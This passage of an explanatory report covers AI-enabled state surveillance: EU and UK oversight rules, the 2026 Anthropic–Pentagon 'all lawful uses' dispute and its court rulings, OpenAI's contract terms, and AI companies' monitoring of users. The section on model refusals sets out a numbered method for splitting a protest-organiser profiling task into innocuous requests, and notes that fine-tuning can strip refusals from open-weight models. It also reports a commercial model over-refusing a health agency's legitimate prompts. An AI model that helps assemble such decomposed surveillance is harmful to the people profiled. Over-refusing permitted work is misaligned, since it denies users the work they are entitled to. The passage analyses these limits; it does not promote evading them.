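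The double lock also depends on what the agency tells the judge. In January 2023 a British tribunal ruled in favour of two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, against MI5, the domestic security service. It found that MI5 had held data unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019 because it had not properly followed the rules on reviewing and deleting it. Ministers kept approving warrants without adequate inquiries, and for part of that period the commissioners approved them without knowing about the problem. The tribunal declined to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data.

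A 2024 British law makes it easier for the agencies to hold large sets of personal data if the people in them have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy, for example because the information is already public. This rule resembles the American third-party doctrine and has the same weakness when AI can learn far more from a collection of public facts than anyone could from each fact separately.

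The European Union's own court has been stricter about phone and internet records. In 2020 it ruled that governments may order companies to keep everyone's records only during a serious threat to national security, and only for a limited time. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2021 that the terrorist threat was serious enough, and let the government continue as long as it reviewed the threat regularly. The government has kept renewing the order, so the emergency exception has become routine.

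Intelligence services' purchases of commercial data are poorly supervised in Europe as well. The policy institute interface recommends that oversight bodies regularly examine the services' logs, check what the services use the data for, and publish as much as the law permits.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act restricts some of the technology itself. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using live facial recognition and similar systems to identify people in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to search for suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing such use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start before getting approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

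The Act also bans companies and governments from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. This ban may be more useful than the limits on live facial recognition because it restricts the supply of named faces against which a face can be matched, although governments still have passport photographs.

The police have more freedom when they run the software on recorded footage. The Act treats this as a high-risk use that requires authorisation, except for the first attempt to identify a suspect. A demonstrator may not care much whether the police identify her during the march or the next morning.

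Hungary came close to testing these limits in 2025, when it banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending was only a minor offence, which would not qualify for any of the exceptions to the AI Act's ban on live facial recognition by police. Whether the Act's ban applied depended partly on whether the police identified people quickly enough for the system to count as live. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest in June, and the police announced that they would not pursue participants, probably more because of the size of the crowd than because of the AI Act.

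The widest gap is for intelligence agencies, because the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company operates it. EU governments insisted on this exemption because the EU treaties leave national security to each country. The Act therefore does not require a security service to get permission before using live facial recognition on a crowd, although police need permission to use the same software to look for a kidnapper. Intelligence agencies are still subject to national law and the European Court of Human Rights, but the court may take years to decide a case, as it did in *Big Brother Watch*.

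### Which rules have worked

Rules changed conduct most clearly when they took data out of an agency's reach or made officers take an extra step before using it. The NSA could no longer browse everyone's call records once they stayed with the phone companies, and FBI agents ran far fewer searches of Section 702 data once their software stopped including it automatically. Neither change required officials to interpret a vague standard each time.

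Rules that depend on the meaning of a word have been much easier to get around. Officials decided that all telephone records were "relevant", France justified a temporary measure by citing a lasting threat, and American agencies do not count buying data as a search. With AI, agencies could do the same with the word "query". A government can usually find a lawyer to defend such an interpretation, and nobody outside the government can dispute it while it is secret.

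A ban on purchases would be among the more effective rules if it kept the data from reaching the agencies at all, but someone would have to enforce it. Oregon, Maryland, Virginia and Connecticut had already outlawed the sale of precise location data, according to Wyden's office, and the ATF still bought access to it.

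## Can AI companies refuse to supply surveillance?

A government that wants the best AI for surveillance usually has to get it from a private company, whose contract can set limits that the law does not. Anthropic had such limits in its terms for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In early 2026 the company refused to remove two of them, and the government tried to exclude it from all federal work.

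### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic's terms let the Defense Department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Department worked under these terms for about two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

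That autumn the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

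The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says no American company had received such a designation before. Within hours OpenAI had its own agreement with the Department.

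Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The designation relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws that are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under one of the laws, but the Department could still stop buying Claude. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private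 company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation did not fit the law Hegseth had cited, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and that he had no authority to order other companies to boycott Anthropic.

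Much of her evidence came from the government's own documents. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later abandoned that claim because Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Department's systems.

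Under Lin's ruling, a company that refuses to supply surveillance can still lose the contract, but the government may not punish it for explaining its refusal in public. Lin did not require the Department to accept Anthropic's limits, since the Department is free to choose its suppliers. She also did not decide whether mass surveillance of Americans with AI would be legal.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. The law in that case, passed in 2018, is broader. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read it to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use, even with good intentions, because what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but it quotes both the majority and the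 dissent at length.

The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch. But the company shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Department cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber" (opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The judges also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

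Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop deception and sabotage, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two rulings are compatible on the law because they interpret different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the one in her case. They are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin's explanation fits the boycott better, because forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for unrelated work did nothing to protect military systems. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is more plausible for the narrower decision to remove Claude from those systems, because the Department wanted the "all lawful uses" clause and had demanded it for months.

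The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would grant the request. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive.

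### Who should set the limits?

Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. If each supplier sets its own rules, what the military may do depends on whose software it uses and how that company's executives define "mass surveillance". Another company might refuse to help investigate violent militias because it sympathised with them. Many people who admire Anthropic's limits would object to that, and the government can fairly say that both refusals rest on the same principle.

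Officials also worried that an officer trying to stop an attack might have to wait for a supplier's permission. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials took this as a sign that the company might interfere, although Amodei assured them that he had no objection to how they had used Claude.

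The democratic argument is weaker because Congress has not debated AI surveillance and decided to allow it. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the limits come from laws that mostly predate the technology, and the government's lawyers interpret those laws first, sometimes in secret. The Department could also have protected its right to decide by buying from another company, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do.

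Anthropic argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", and that lawmakers did not have such uses in mind when they drafted the current rules. It also said that Claude was not reliable enough for the work and might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, an analyst might ask about a foreign company's suppliers and receive detailed profiles of the Americans who work for them.

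That is a good reason to want limits, but a weaker reason to rely on Anthropic to maintain them. The company had already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and nothing obliges its future managers to keep the remaining two.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but it wants Congress to restrict the surveillance itself so that people's privacy doesn't depend on a company's contracts or goodwill. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, similarly said that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies", TechRadar reports.

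EFF is right that only a statute would bind every supplier and every agency. But a company can change its contract terms in days, while Congress has failed for years to ban the purchase of personal data.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei when they met that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. One was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had accepted "all lawful use" of its Grok models in classified systems, according to news reports that February. Those reports mentioned no separate limit on surveillance.

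OpenAI published some of its contract terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows use "for all lawful purposes". The original surveillance clause was that the system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", with the addition "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the existing laws and directives listed just before.

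This clause prohibited very little. It still allowed monitoring with some constraints, and its last phrase could mean that it banned only what was already illegal. It also covered only "private information", so the Department could still use data bought from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains.

After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the Department added wording on 2 March that bars the Department from "intentionally" using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Department also agreed that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

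The addition is an improvement because it names purchased data. But it still begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and Tech Policy Press asks how "intentionally" and "deliberate" would apply to Americans whose information appears in a large dataset collected for another purpose. For example, if an analyst had the model search millions of purchased phone locations for a foreign spy's contacts, the model would have to examine the movements of many Americans, but the analyst could say that the spy was the only intended target.

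OpenAI also says the Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The contract language OpenAI published does not include that promise. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" had only raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government.

The word "lawful" matters so much in these contracts because a clause permitting all lawful uses permits whatever Congress has not forbidden, and American surveillance law has large gaps, especially for data that agencies buy. OpenAI says the Department told it that mass domestic surveillance was already illegal and that it had no plans to do it. If so, Anthropic's ban would not have prevented anything the Department planned to do. Either the two sides meant different things by "mass surveillance", or the Department objected to any supplier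 setting limits, even on things it did not plan to do.

The law can also change after a company signs a contract. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance laws and policies as they exist today, so that later changes would not loosen the limits. The published extract is less clear, because it gives a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, but on surveillance it refers to "applicable" laws and directives, which could include later ones.

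OpenAI has a better argument about enforcement. Anthropic's terms for the Department had firmer wording, but the company could not see how the Department used Claude. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters on them and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. It says this lets it check whether the Department keeps to the limits, and it could end the contract if not.

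That control carries a legal risk, because the D.C. Circuit held that a supplier's power to shape what its AI will do can make the supplier a security risk, whatever its motives. The Department has agreed to OpenAI's filters, but a later defence secretary who objected to them could cite that ruling.

Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI out of the Pentagon, but it probably helped improve OpenAI's terms, because the criticism that led to the March wording grew out of the dispute. Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties for refusing could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, a loss that a smaller company might not survive.

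The government still wanted Anthropic's products. Lin cites news reports from around April that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Her order does not describe the terms of the deployment.

### When the model itself refuses

A company can also train its models to refuse certain requests, so that a limit does not depend only on the customer keeping a promise. This could replace part of the check lost when AI replaces people who might have refused an order. But copies of a model share the same training, so a government that obtained a compliant model would not have to worry that some copies would refuse, as it would with 10,000 border guards.

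In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A model's refusals can therefore hinder a government agency, but they may block requests the agency has good reason to make, and the company can loosen the limits for a customer it trusts.

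Refusals also depend on the model recognising what it is being asked to do. Someone who wants a list of a city's leading protest organisers could split the job into harmless-looking pieces:

1. Write a program that saves public posts from a list of web pages.
2. Sort these posts by subject.
3. Find accounts that probably belong to the same person.
4. Rank the accounts by how often others repeat what they post.
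5. Match the names in this table to the addresses in that one.

A marketing company might ask for any of these. If someone makes each request in a new conversation, the model never receives the whole list. Many people would not need to disguise their purpose, since ChatGPT gave substantial help with most of the plainly worded surveillance requests in Hussain's test.

A company could look for such patterns across all of a customer's conversations. But the customer could divide the work among several accounts or companies, or do the suspicious steps with an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run it privately. The developer cannot see what those private copies are doing or take them back. Further training can also remove most of the model's refusals fairly cheaply.

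Refusals are a weak barrier to routine surveillance because describing camera footage or sorting posts does not require the most capable model. Dwarkesh Patel based his estimate for watching every American camera on the price of an open model. Refusals should be more useful against work that only the best models can do, such as finding new ways to break into phones, but only until open models can do it too.

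### AI companies watch their users too

A company that wants to catch misuse has to monitor its customers. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that detect activity the company considers harmful in real time and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The company can therefore monitor members of the public much more closely than the Pentagon.

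This monitoring can expose government surveillance. OpenAI needed it to ban the accounts behind the tool for finding human rights demonstrations. But monitoring also gives companies access to the fears, plans and fantasies that people type into a chatbot, and someone has to decide when to tell the police.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a Canadian user's conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to alert the police, according to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the user but did not report the conversations, because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The public learned of OpenAI's decision that month.

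OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Later that month it told the Canadian government that it had lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police, and that it would have reported the account under the new threshold. No one can know whether a report would have prevented the killings, but it would have given the police a chance to look into the user months earlier.

A company would also have to report many people who would never attack anyone. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a service's 500 million users writes something as alarming, and that 20 of those 50,000 people later attack someone. Reporting them all would give the police the names of 49,980 people who were writing fiction, venting their anger or describing thoughts they would never act on. A higher threshold for reporting would spare most of them but miss some attackers. People who need help might also stop confiding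 in a chatbot if they thought it could report them to the police.

If the software flags a user's conversation, the user may never learn that an employee read it, why the company did or did not report it, or whether the police now have a file. To make this monitoring more accountable, companies could publish their criteria and the number of people they report each year, and let independent auditors examine a sample of the decisions. They could also tell users about a report after a delay, as some propose for secret police searches.
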